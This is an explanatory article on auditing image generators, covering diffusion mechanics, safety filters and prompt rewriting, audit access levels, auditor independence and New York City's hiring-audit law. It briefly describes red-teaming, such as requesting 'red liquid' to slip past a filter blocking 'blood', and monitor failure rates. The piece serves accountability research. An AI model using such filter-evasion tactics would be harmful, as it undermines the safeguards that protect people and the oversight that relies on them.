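# Auditing image generators: how third-party audits work and what they can establish

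## What there is to audit in an image generator

A text-to-image generator is software that makes pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. Most of the leading generators use a diffusion model, a neural network that makes an image by removing noise step by step. People use generators for illustration, advertising and play, but also to make fake news photographs and sexual images of people without their consent. Some generators also add stereotypes that the prompt didn't include. Companies, academic researchers, hired assessors and regulators therefore check generators for such problems. Many of these checks are called audits. An audit is a check of a system or organisation against a stated standard, by someone who reports a finding.

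An auditor first has to define what they are auditing. "Image generator" may mean a trained network alone, or the network together with the filters and other software that a company runs around it, and the same test can give different results for each.

### From prompt to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion. Many later generators have a broadly similar design. To train such a model, developers add random noise to captioned images and adjust the network until it can predict the noise from the noisy image and the caption.

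Generation begins with a text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into lists of numbers the diffusion model can use. Early systems used CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which describes building a fully open generator, reports that recent systems often use a large language model instead. The software then draws a grid of random noise, determined by a number called the seed. At each step, the diffusion model uses the encoded prompt to help predict the noise in the grid, and the software removes part of that noise. The *i1* experiments used 250 steps. The grid is smaller than the final picture (compression by a factor of 8 turns a 512-by-512 image into a 64-by-64 grid), so a last network, the decoder, expands the clean grid into pixels.

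An image generator produces the same image each time it is given the same prompt, settings and seed, but changing the seed changes the image. Each prompt therefore corresponds to a distribution of possible images, and an auditor who has looked at one image has seen a single sample from it.

The guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual method. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the software combines the two:

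guided prediction = (1 + *w*) × (prediction with prompt) − *w* × (prediction without prompt)

At *w* = 0, the result is the ordinary prediction. As *w* grows, the result moves further in the direction the prompt shifts the prediction, and the images become less varied. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that raising the guidance scale from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered two measures of image variety. A count of the men among generated nurses could therefore differ between two guidance scales even if the model is unchanged.

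Not every product works this way. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive in an addendum to the model's system card, the safety document that the company publishes with a release. An autoregressive model builds a picture piece by piece in sequence, much as a language model builds a sentence. OpenAI declined to say which method ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). When the method is undisclosed, an outside auditor cannot assume that the product has a guidance scale. The layers around the model raise the same problems whichever method it uses.

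### What a company adds around the model

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists the layers of safeguards in one current product. A language model checks each request and refuses those that break policy. Another model, called a monitor, checks the text and any uploaded images before they reach the generator, and the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also attaches metadata about the image's origin and embeds a watermark, an invisible signal in the pixels that software can detect.

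Many services also use a language model to rewrite prompts, which users rarely notice. One reason is technical, since Zeng and colleagues found that models trained on long captions are stronger but do poorly on short prompts unless these are expanded first. Rewriting is also a safety measure. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT removed the names of public figures from prompts and replaced branded objects with generic ones. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues note in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) that users typically cannot turn the rewriting off. Users also cannot see the rewritten prompt on the web interfaces, though some companies return it through their programming interfaces (APIs). xAI, the maker of Grok, stopped returning it around March 2026, before the researchers could collect their data.

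An image generation system is the model together with everything around it, such as the step in DALL·E 3 that rewrites a user's prompt before it reaches the model. When Urman and colleagues sent DALL·E 3 the prompt "a family" in January 2025, the model received a description of a family of five at a picnic in a sunny park, with an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. OpenAI had written in 2023 that DALL·E 3 by default tended to show people who looked white, female and young, and that the company had tuned the rewriting to counter this. An auditor who could send "a family" straight to the model would therefore probably report a skew, while an auditor who tested the whole system would report a carefully mixed family. Both reports would be correct, and the auditors would need to see the rewritten prompt to explain why they differed.

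Rewriting a prompt can also add a bias that the image model lacks. A request for an opposition politician in Australia came back with the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground. To find out where such details come from, Urman and colleagues took prompts about the US, the UK, Australia and India and had OpenAI's GPT-Image rewrite them. They ran the original and rewritten prompts through two open models that do no rewriting, had another model describe the images, and compared the descriptions. For Australia, "outback" and "kangaroo" stood out only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the image models produced bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too. Since the rewrites came from one system and the images from others, the experiment establishes that rewriting can cause stereotyped images, but not how large the effect is inside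 GPT-Image itself.

Filters also create a gap between what a model generates and what users see. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports results before and after filtering. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and generated 3,112 images from them. An automated grader judged that 685 (22.0%) broke policy. The prompt and image checks together would have caught 658 of those, leaving 27, or 0.9% of the total. In the product's "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before drawing, 6.7% of images broke policy before the checks and 0.8% (58 of 6,944) after them. A tester who saw only what reaches the user would find the two modes about equally safe, but if the filters failed, the other mode would show users forbidden images about three times as often as thinking mode.

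Whether an audit should cover the model or the whole system depends on which the public can access. People who use a hosted service use the whole system, including its filters. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone can run the model without the filters, so an audit that finds no problems on the developer's own website covers very little of what people can do with the model.

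### Audits and other kinds of test

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, meant to produce accountability. Several other activities produce similar-looking evidence but do not meet that definition.

A benchmark evaluation runs a fixed set of prompts and scores the results. DPG-Bench, one of the benchmarks Zeng and colleagues use, includes prompts such as a floral handbag beside a sliced avocado on a metal table, and a model that can interpret images scores how well each picture matches its prompt. The scores are used to compare models, not to pass or fail them. In red teaming, people deliberately search for failures, for example by asking for "red liquid" where a filter would block "blood". OpenAI cautioned in the DALL·E 3 card that it does not intend red teaming as a comprehensive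 assessment of every risk. The caution is fair, because a list of successful attacks gives little idea of how common the failures are or what the attackers missed. In an inspection, a public authority uses legal powers to check, usually, records, premises or a running system, and the inspected party cannot simply decline.

An audit may draw on any of these, but it ends with a finding on whether this system or company meets that standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. It also requires deep access to non-public information for the audits it proposes for the most advanced AI developers. Urman and colleagues used only public APIs, so their study is an audit in Birhane and colleagues' sense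 but would not meet that requirement.

In an internal audit, staff of the company that built or runs the system examine it. In a third-party audit, someone independent of the company does so, with or without its cooperation. Birhane and colleagues use "internal" more broadly, for any auditor with a contract with the company, including an outside firm that it hires. Insiders can see a great deal but have reasons to be lenient. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at a 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Stanford HAI reported in *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access they would need to assess risk.

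Access comes in several forms, which Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish for AI in general. For an image generator they come to this:

- Black-box access: the auditor can send prompts and see the resulting images, and nothing else.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also sees some internal signals or settings, such as the model's noise predictions at each step.
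- White-box access: the auditor can inspect and run the model's weights.
- Outside-the-box access: the auditor sees material other than the model, such as training data, documentation, logs, internal test results and staff.

### The four parts of accountability

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum: the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, adds the need to establish facts and to have standards for judging them. Publishing a result is therefore not enough for accountability, which on these accounts has four parts: a standard, evidence, a party who must answer, and a consequence.

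Suppose a law forbids image generation services from producing sexual images of real people without their consent. The law is the standard, and a tester's record of prompts and resulting images is the evidence. The company that runs the service must answer for the images, and the consequence is a fine or an order to withdraw the feature. An audit mainly supplies the evidence. OpenAI's count of 27 missed images is also useful evidence, but OpenAI set the policy, wrote the prompts, ran the grader and published the total. Nothing in that process requires it to answer to anyone for those images.

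Missing parts are a common problem. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some led to the accountability their authors wanted.

### Six kinds of claim

People look to audits of image generators to support claims of six kinds, and evidence that settles one may leave the others untouched.

1. *The system can do X.* One image is enough. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that the system occasionally drew public figures whom the user had not named, and a single such picture establishes that it can.

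2. *The system does X at a certain rate.* In the same trial, OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests and found public figures in about 3,500 images, which it put at under 2.6%. A rate belongs to the prompts behind it. Those requests came from early users, whereas the 0.9% for Images 2.0 came from prompts that OpenAI wrote to cause trouble, so it would be a mistake to read the lower figure as the safer product.

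3. *The system does not do X.* For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that 0.00% of its extremism prompts led to a forbidden image reaching the user. It gives no count for the category, but the percentages are what a set of 39 prompts would produce (the previous version's 2.56% would be one failure in 39). If the set was that small, the zero is encouraging and a long way from "never".

4. *The developer trained the model on X.* A photographer may claim that her pictures are in the training set, or a company that it used only licensed ones. Possession of the model does not settle this by itself, and Zeng and colleagues point out that developers of the leading open-weight models generally do not disclose their training data. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 names public internet material, partners' data and users' contributions as sources, which is too general to tell anyone whether a given photograph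 was among them.

5. *The system in use is the one the auditor tested.* DALL·E 3 had different safeguards in ChatGPT and in the API, so the same prompt could give different pictures on the same day. OpenAI limits its Images 2.5 findings to the model and safeguard configurations it evaluated. Companies also keep changing their products, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

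6. *The company took proper care.* Here the pictures themselves are weak evidence, because a careful company can still release a system that fails. An auditor would want to know whether the company tested for nude images of real people before launch, what it found, and who decided that the fix was good enough. After the DALL·E 3 trial, OpenAI extended its blocklist of public figures and added a filter to remove images of them, and internal records could show how it reached that decision and whether it checked the result. Brundage and colleagues expect third-party audits to help document reasonable care, the standard that courts apply in negligence cases, before any harm has occurred.

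## How an audit is organised and who carries it out

An audit of an image generator follows roughly the same steps as an audit of a factory or a bank. Someone decides what the audit covers and which standard applies. The company and the auditor agree on access, the auditor gathers evidence and reaches a finding, the company replies, a report comes out, and later somebody checks whether the company has fixed the faults. A bad decision at one step weakens every step after it, so an audit can complete them all and still establish very little.

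### The steps, and who decides at each

Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their non-public information. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit that HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documentation of a single HireVue assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. The maker of an image generator could similarly submit its most heavily filtered app for audit and leave out its API, where the safeguards may differ. Readers could easily mistake an accurate finding about the app for a finding about the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this error "portfolio blindness", and they want auditors to be free to change the scope when a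 problem comes up partway through.

The standard has to be precise enough that a system can fail it. Raji and colleagues suggest that an auditor could ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of the US Fair Housing Act, instead of asking "Is there bias?" An image generator could be tested against "the service does not produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent", but not against "the company is committed to responsible creativity". A company that chooses its own standard can choose one it is sure to meet. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised 100% accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, but this claim did not address the lawsuits over where it had got its pictures of faces. Tests by public bodies can also have gaps. The US standards institute NIST regularly tests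 face recognition software, but it did not measure differences between demographic groups before 2019. It therefore missed for years that the software could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

One remedy is to write the criteria down before the audit starts. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) does this for New York City's law on hiring software, using the legal text and the auditors' experience to set criteria on unequal outcomes, governance and risk assessment.

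The access agreement is a contract that can set what the auditor may examine, for how long, and what they may say afterwards. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers negotiate most of these contracts one at a time and keep them confidential, and some never name the outside evaluators they used. They propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as established auditing standards allow. Otherwise the missing material falls outside the audit's scope, and the company faces no consequence for refusing.

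Once the auditor starts gathering evidence, the main danger is that the company prepares for the test. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 hospitals in England, where patients rated the wards cleaner in periods when inspectors came. They also cite an analysis of monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, which missed several major violations, partly because managers screened the documents and interviews beforehand. An image company that sees the auditor's prompts can block only those prompts. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also want auditors to register their questions, measures and pass marks in advance, so that they can't choose the test after seeing the results.

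The auditor makes the finding, but two competent auditors may reach different ones. In a study that Raji and colleagues cite, food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Auditors who have to decide whether a generated picture is "sexualised" or "demeaning" probably need the same preparation. The wording of a finding also matters, because a press release that leaves out its limits changes what the auditor claimed. In a sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for a short audit, the auditor reports no sign that the system could dependably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but limits this finding to three weeks of testing through an API.

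A right of reply lets the company correct factual errors and supply evidence the auditor overlooked. It becomes a veto if the company can hold back or rewrite the report. HireVue communicated its audit's results to the public only through its own public relations channels. Brundage and colleagues instead propose recording the company's objections and how the auditor dealt with them, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration.

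A company can also publish an audit in name only. HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results of its audit. Some redaction is reasonable, because a full report may contain trade secrets or instructions for getting round a filter, and both proposals allow for a public summary with a fuller version for those who need it. Raji and colleagues would also enter every audit in a register, so that a company could not commission several and mention only the one it liked.

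Follow-up is the easiest step to omit, because by then everyone has the report. Facebook had said it would stop discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements, but Raji and colleagues note that recurring audits revealed it was still doing so.

### An internal audit and its documents

Many of the documents an outside auditor would want exist only if someone inside the company wrote them at the time. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020) sets out an internal audit that produces such documents in five stages, abbreviated SMACTR: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper follows an imaginary consultancy through two jobs, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens for child abuse.

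During scoping, the auditors read the product requirements and the company's declared principles, then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. They do hardly any work on the system itself at this stage. During mapping, they record who built what, interview the engineers, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the foreseeable ways a product can fail and ranking them for testing. For the photo booth, the list includes failures with people who smile differently, such as some autistic people and people from cultures where it is normal to look serious in photographs.

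In artifact collection, the auditors check that the documentation exists, including a model card, which describes a model's purpose and how well it performs for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes how a dataset was created. The datasheet for the booth's training pictures shows that 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. If documents are missing, the auditors may be able to make the product team write them, or may do so themselves.

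In the testing stage, the auditors try to provoke the failures on their list and chart each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a plan for fixing the problems. For example, the booth might need retraining on more varied faces, and the company might shelve the child abuse tool. The auditors also compile a summary report and a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry that lets a later reader reconstruct the key decisions.

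For an image generator, such a file would be good evidence of whether the company took proper care. But the company supplies the principles, employs the auditors and receives the report. The paper acknowledges that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit. Outsiders benefit only if the company shows them the file or someone can force it to.

### Checking procedures and checking results

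*Auditing large language models* (Mökander and colleagues, 2023) divides the work by layer instead of by stage, and calls for independent outside auditors at every layer. The plan is for language models, but it also suits image generators, because in both cases one company often trains a general model and others build products on it. For example, one company might train an image model that another uses in an app for making profile portraits.

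A governance audit examines the company that trained the model. The auditors review how it makes decisions and manages quality, create a record of the model's development, and map who is responsible for what. They need access to documents, staff and premises. A model audit then tests the model before anyone adapts it. For language models, the paper suggests testing performance, robustness to unexpected prompts, how easily someone can extract training data, and truthfulness. All of these tests except truthfulness are fairly easy to apply to image generators. Finally, an application audit examines whether the portrait app's purpose is legal, whether the app fits the uses the model's developer intended, and how it affects people, both before launch and continuously afterwards.

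The layers depend on one another. The governance audit establishes the intended uses, the model audit records the model's limits, and the app's auditor checks the app against both. A model audit alone would not be enough, because whether a set of pictures discriminates unlawfully depends on where and how someone uses them, which nobody knows when the model is new.

Governance audits check a company's procedures, while model and application audits check results, so a company can pass one kind and fail the other. It may run every test its policy requires and still release a generator that draws nude pictures of real people, because the tests were poor. Or its generator may happen to pass with no procedure in place, leaving nothing to stop the next update from failing. Results can sometimes be evidence about procedure. For example, researchers found that commercial software for classifying gender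 was less accurate for darker-skinned women, and all the companies improved their products quickly once the research came out. Mökander and colleagues infer that the cause had been inadequate risk management, since a hard technical limit would have taken longer to overcome.

The paper also distinguishes compliance audits, which compare a system with fixed rules, from risk audits, which are open-ended investigations of what could go wrong. It argues that compliance audits alone are not enough, because the technology changes faster than the rules. That is plausible for image generators, where a new editing feature can create a kind of abuse that no existing rule covers. But an open-ended audit is hard to fail, so it is less useful for holding anyone to account.

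### What companies have promised

An auditor who checks procedure needs a procedure that the company has committed to. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, documents that explain how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

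Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially by adopting practices already in use. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest for governance, at 75% against 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

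Most of the companies word their commitments loosely, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. An auditor cannot find a company in breach of a promise to consider something. Some companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a commitment. California's law SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. Such fines may give companies a reason to keep the wording loose.

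The scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment. They don't measure how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, and a careful company with a thin document would score badly. The frameworks also concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a high score would be little evidence of how a company handles sexual images or stereotypes. For an image generator, the more relevant promises are usually in the company's usage policy and system card, and an auditor could also check which sentences in those documents the company could be shown to have broken.

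### Audits by ordinary users

Users can test an image generator without a contract, and they choose their own questions. Some of the harms they notice are missing from experts' lists. *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Mack and colleagues in which 25 people with disabilities reviewed generated pictures. The reviewers identified stereotypes that went beyond existing classifications of harm. The pictures mostly showed disabled people in wheelchairs and made them look sad, lonely and inactive.

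In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system to help users audit image generators. They first watched 11 people, 10 of whom had never used an image generator, look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion. The participants tended to form a hunch and vary the prompt. One tried "An African man and his car", then added "in the U.S.", then "in Africa". Most did not think to draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to, and they found more when they did. For example, one participant had more to say about pictures of places they had lived, and another about pictures of familiar jobs.

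WeAudit shows the results of two prompts side by side, lets users see and discuss what others have found, and gives them a structured form for reporting their own findings. Forty-five people used it over three weeks to audit Stable Diffusion. The researchers then showed the reports to 10 people who work on generative AI in industry, who found them useful and could imagine adding the system to their own testing. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a company changed a model because of a report.

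Vipera addresses a different difficulty, the number of images. One auditor whom Huang and colleagues interviewed had generated about 300 images, 30 for each of 10 occupations, and had used an AI model to record who appeared in them. Others checked images by eye, commonly around 10 at a time. Vipera sorts the contents of many images into a tree of objects and their attributes, with counts, and uses a language model to suggest further prompts and criteria to check. Twenty-four people with some experience of auditing, four of them experts, tried the full system and three versions with parts removed. With both the tree and the suggestions, they explored more prompts, images and criteria than with neither, and on average reported less effort.

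Exploring more does not necessarily find more real faults, and the counts depend on software that makes mistakes. An interviewee who had used such tools put their accuracy at about 90%. At that accuracy, a small difference between two groups of pictures may come from labelling errors. Audits of this kind are best at discovering generator behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, and are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs.

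### How much confidence a finding deserves

An auditor's statement that a company's safeguards work is harder to interpret than a picture that a user finds. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on such a statement. The level describes the auditor's confidence, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

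| Level | Usual duration | What the auditors work from | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, some internal information, the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internal signals, extensive documents, interviews across departments, some monitoring | Problems in systems they did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
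| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that defeats the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

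The important boundary is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because auditors up to AAL-2 assume that the company is not trying to deceive them, though they may catch mistakes and sloppiness. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. An AAL-2 auditor would confirm that the audited model is the one in use, and might also repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the company followed its release procedure.

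In January 2026 the proposal described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in current practice. One of the few examples came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

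Whether the proposal covers an image generator depends on who makes it. The proposal applies to general-purpose systems within about a year of the state of the art, and its list of risks includes CSAM and intimate images made without consent. An audit of OpenAI or Google would cover the whole company, including its image generator. A small firm that makes only an image model might fall outside the scheme and probably could not afford an audit, even though its model may be easier to misuse.

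Readers of any audit need to know how it was carried out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record. An audit card states who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also gives the reasons for the main choices, the assumptions and the limitations. One useful entry lists the changes, such as further training or a new filter, that would make the findings out of date.

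The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. Some reports came from developers and some from outside evaluators. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were selected and paid. Thirteen of the 20 reports had nothing on access, and 17 had nothing on selection or payment. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that admitted to having no outside review and explained why could get full marks for that item. A reader therefore cannot tell from a low score whether the evaluation itself was bad.

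### Who picks and pays the auditor

The missing information on payment matters because there is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects their findings. In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common fund instead of from the firm they audited. Because auditors were randomly assigned, it is unlikely that the more accurate ones just had more honest clients. Other studies in their review support this. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones. Emissions testing stations with more opportunity to sell the customer other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Across nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before.

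*Outsider Oversight* compares 13 audit regimes, including those for organic food, children's products and nursing homes, on five features: how the target and scope are chosen, how independent the auditor is, what access and legal protection the auditor has, what professional standards apply, and what must happen after the audit. Ten of the regimes use third parties. In six of those the auditee selects and pays the auditor, and in four a regulator does. All six regimes in which the auditee pays require auditors to hold accreditation, which they can lose, but only two require them to rotate between clients. AI companies mostly select and pay their auditors too, but without the accreditation requirement.

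Raji and colleagues warn that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the organisation being audited picks and pays the auditor and sets the scope and access, and little has to happen afterwards. For AI, they propose an oversight board that would accredit auditors, set standards and discipline auditors who break them. The board or a regulator would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay. A national incident reporting system would help determine whom to audit. Journalists, law firms and public interest groups could also be auditors, since academics may prefer new questions to ones that matter to the people affected.

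The evidence comes from other industries, and the paper acknowledges that its selection is incomplete and that the features may interact. Independence can also reduce expertise, because an auditor who knows a company well may understand its systems better. Studies of mandatory rotation have produced mixed results. Mökander and colleagues argue that audits need active collaboration between auditor and developer, but acknowledge reasonable doubts about how independent such an audit can be. One reason for doubt is that the company may help to frame the questions, as HireVue's competitor Pymetrics did in its "cooperative audit".

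Qualified people are also scarce, and Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that need auditing. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the auditee, make everyone else on the team disclose theirs, and let recent employees work only on narrow technical tasks. In financial auditing, getting 10% or 15% of a firm's fees from one client is often treated as a threat to independence, but that limit may be impractical when there are so few clients. Their paper called for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the auditee, and it rules out such payment at AAL-3. At lower levels, the auditee may therefore still pay for now, provided that the auditor discloses this conflict of interest, which the trial found to affect results.

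### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 makes third-party audits compulsory for software that employers use to select people for jobs or promotion. The City Council passed it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms and their publication. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

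The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each race and gender category:

impact ratio = (selection rate of the category) ÷ (selection rate of the most selected category)

If a tool selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The law therefore has a definite measure, which most audits of image generators lack. However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law does not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. Audits of image generators involve a similar choice between testing the model and testing the system that contains it. The auditor also has to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

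A more basic weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes. Only 19 audits appeared in the first six months. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may use no such software and others may have decided that theirs does not count. Outsiders cannot distinguish these employers from ones that are ignoring the law, so these counts are hard to use as evidence of either compliance or violation. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law "has not effectively established an auditing regime", partly because it does not define its key terms clearly.

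Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city department responsible. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a technology vendor's site, summarises the findings. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same 32 companies. The department had received two complaints in two years. When the investigators made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, staff routed three correctly.

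People may have made only two complaints because job applicants often do not know that software has screened them, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. The department had particular trouble spotting violations by employers who disclosed nothing, so an employer who published a flawed audit was easier to catch than one who published none.

The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note that advises employers to expect a stricter approach. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including staff training, written enforcement procedures and more checks on its own initiative. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

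## What the auditor is allowed to see

An auditor under New York City's hiring law can calculate an impact ratio from a list of applicants and the software's decisions about them. Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, therefore doubt that such an audit needs more than black-box access. Auditors need greater access to check many claims about image generators, but companies usually resist giving it because it could expose trade secrets, users' private data or ways around the safeguards.

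### Images only

An auditor with black-box access to a diffusion system sends prompts and gets back images or refusals. These outputs can show that the system is capable of a behavior, and they support an estimate of how often it occurs for the auditor's prompts under the settings the company was using. They are much weaker evidence that the system never behaves that way, because a finite number of queries can't guarantee that without further assumptions.

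The auditor also can't separate the model from the software around it. If a request for a nude picture of a politician is refused, the model may be unable to draw one, or a filter may have blocked it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of queries can keep testers of a commercial product from getting statistically significant results. A company can offer better black-box access by letting the auditor query the model before release, with the filters off and enough time to work. Auditors often get little time. The testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK government's AI institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

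Pictures alone are poor evidence about training data. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), which develops black-box tests for language models, concludes that evidence from such tests cannot by itself prove that a developer trained on specific data. Pictures can provide some evidence of whether a service still runs the generator that an auditor certified. *FARE* (2026) describes a test for this, but assumes that the company was honest when the auditor collected the original images.

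Black-box access poses a small risk to the company's secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people can use an ordinary API to work out characteristics of a model, extract training data or train a copy. A company that sells its service to the public already takes that risk with every customer.

### Seeds, settings and filter decisions

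"Grey-box" has no fixed meaning. Casper and colleagues use it for access to limited information from inside a model, such as its neuron activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, prompts and configuration that a business has when it deploys someone else's model. For a diffusion system, grey-box access could cover the seed, the guidance scale, the rewritten prompt, each filter's decision and the noise predictions.

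Access to the filter decisions and generation settings lets an auditor support claims about failure rates at particular settings and about which part of the system is responsible. An auditor who sees the filter decisions can calculate failure rates before and after filtering, as OpenAI did for Images 2.0. An auditor who can set the seed can regenerate some of the company's own test pictures and check that they match.

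*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that uses records of the generation process. The company runs the generator under agreed conditions and gives the auditor the partly denoised images, seeds, guidance scales and sampler settings. The auditor uses them to train a small model that predicts how masculine or feminine CLIP would rate the person in the finished image at guidance scales the company never ran.

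The researchers tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three prompts. To pass, a prompt's average score had to stay within 0.10 of an even 0.5 at every guidance scale. The lawyer and librarian prompts both failed. The lawyer usually looked masculine, with an estimated worst gap between 0.37 and 0.47, and the librarian usually looked feminine, with a gap between 0.41 and 0.51. The result for the scientist was inconclusive, with a range of 0.07 to 0.17. A version of the generator modified for fairness narrowed the lawyer's gap to between 0.16 and 0.26 but still failed on the lawyer and librarian prompts.

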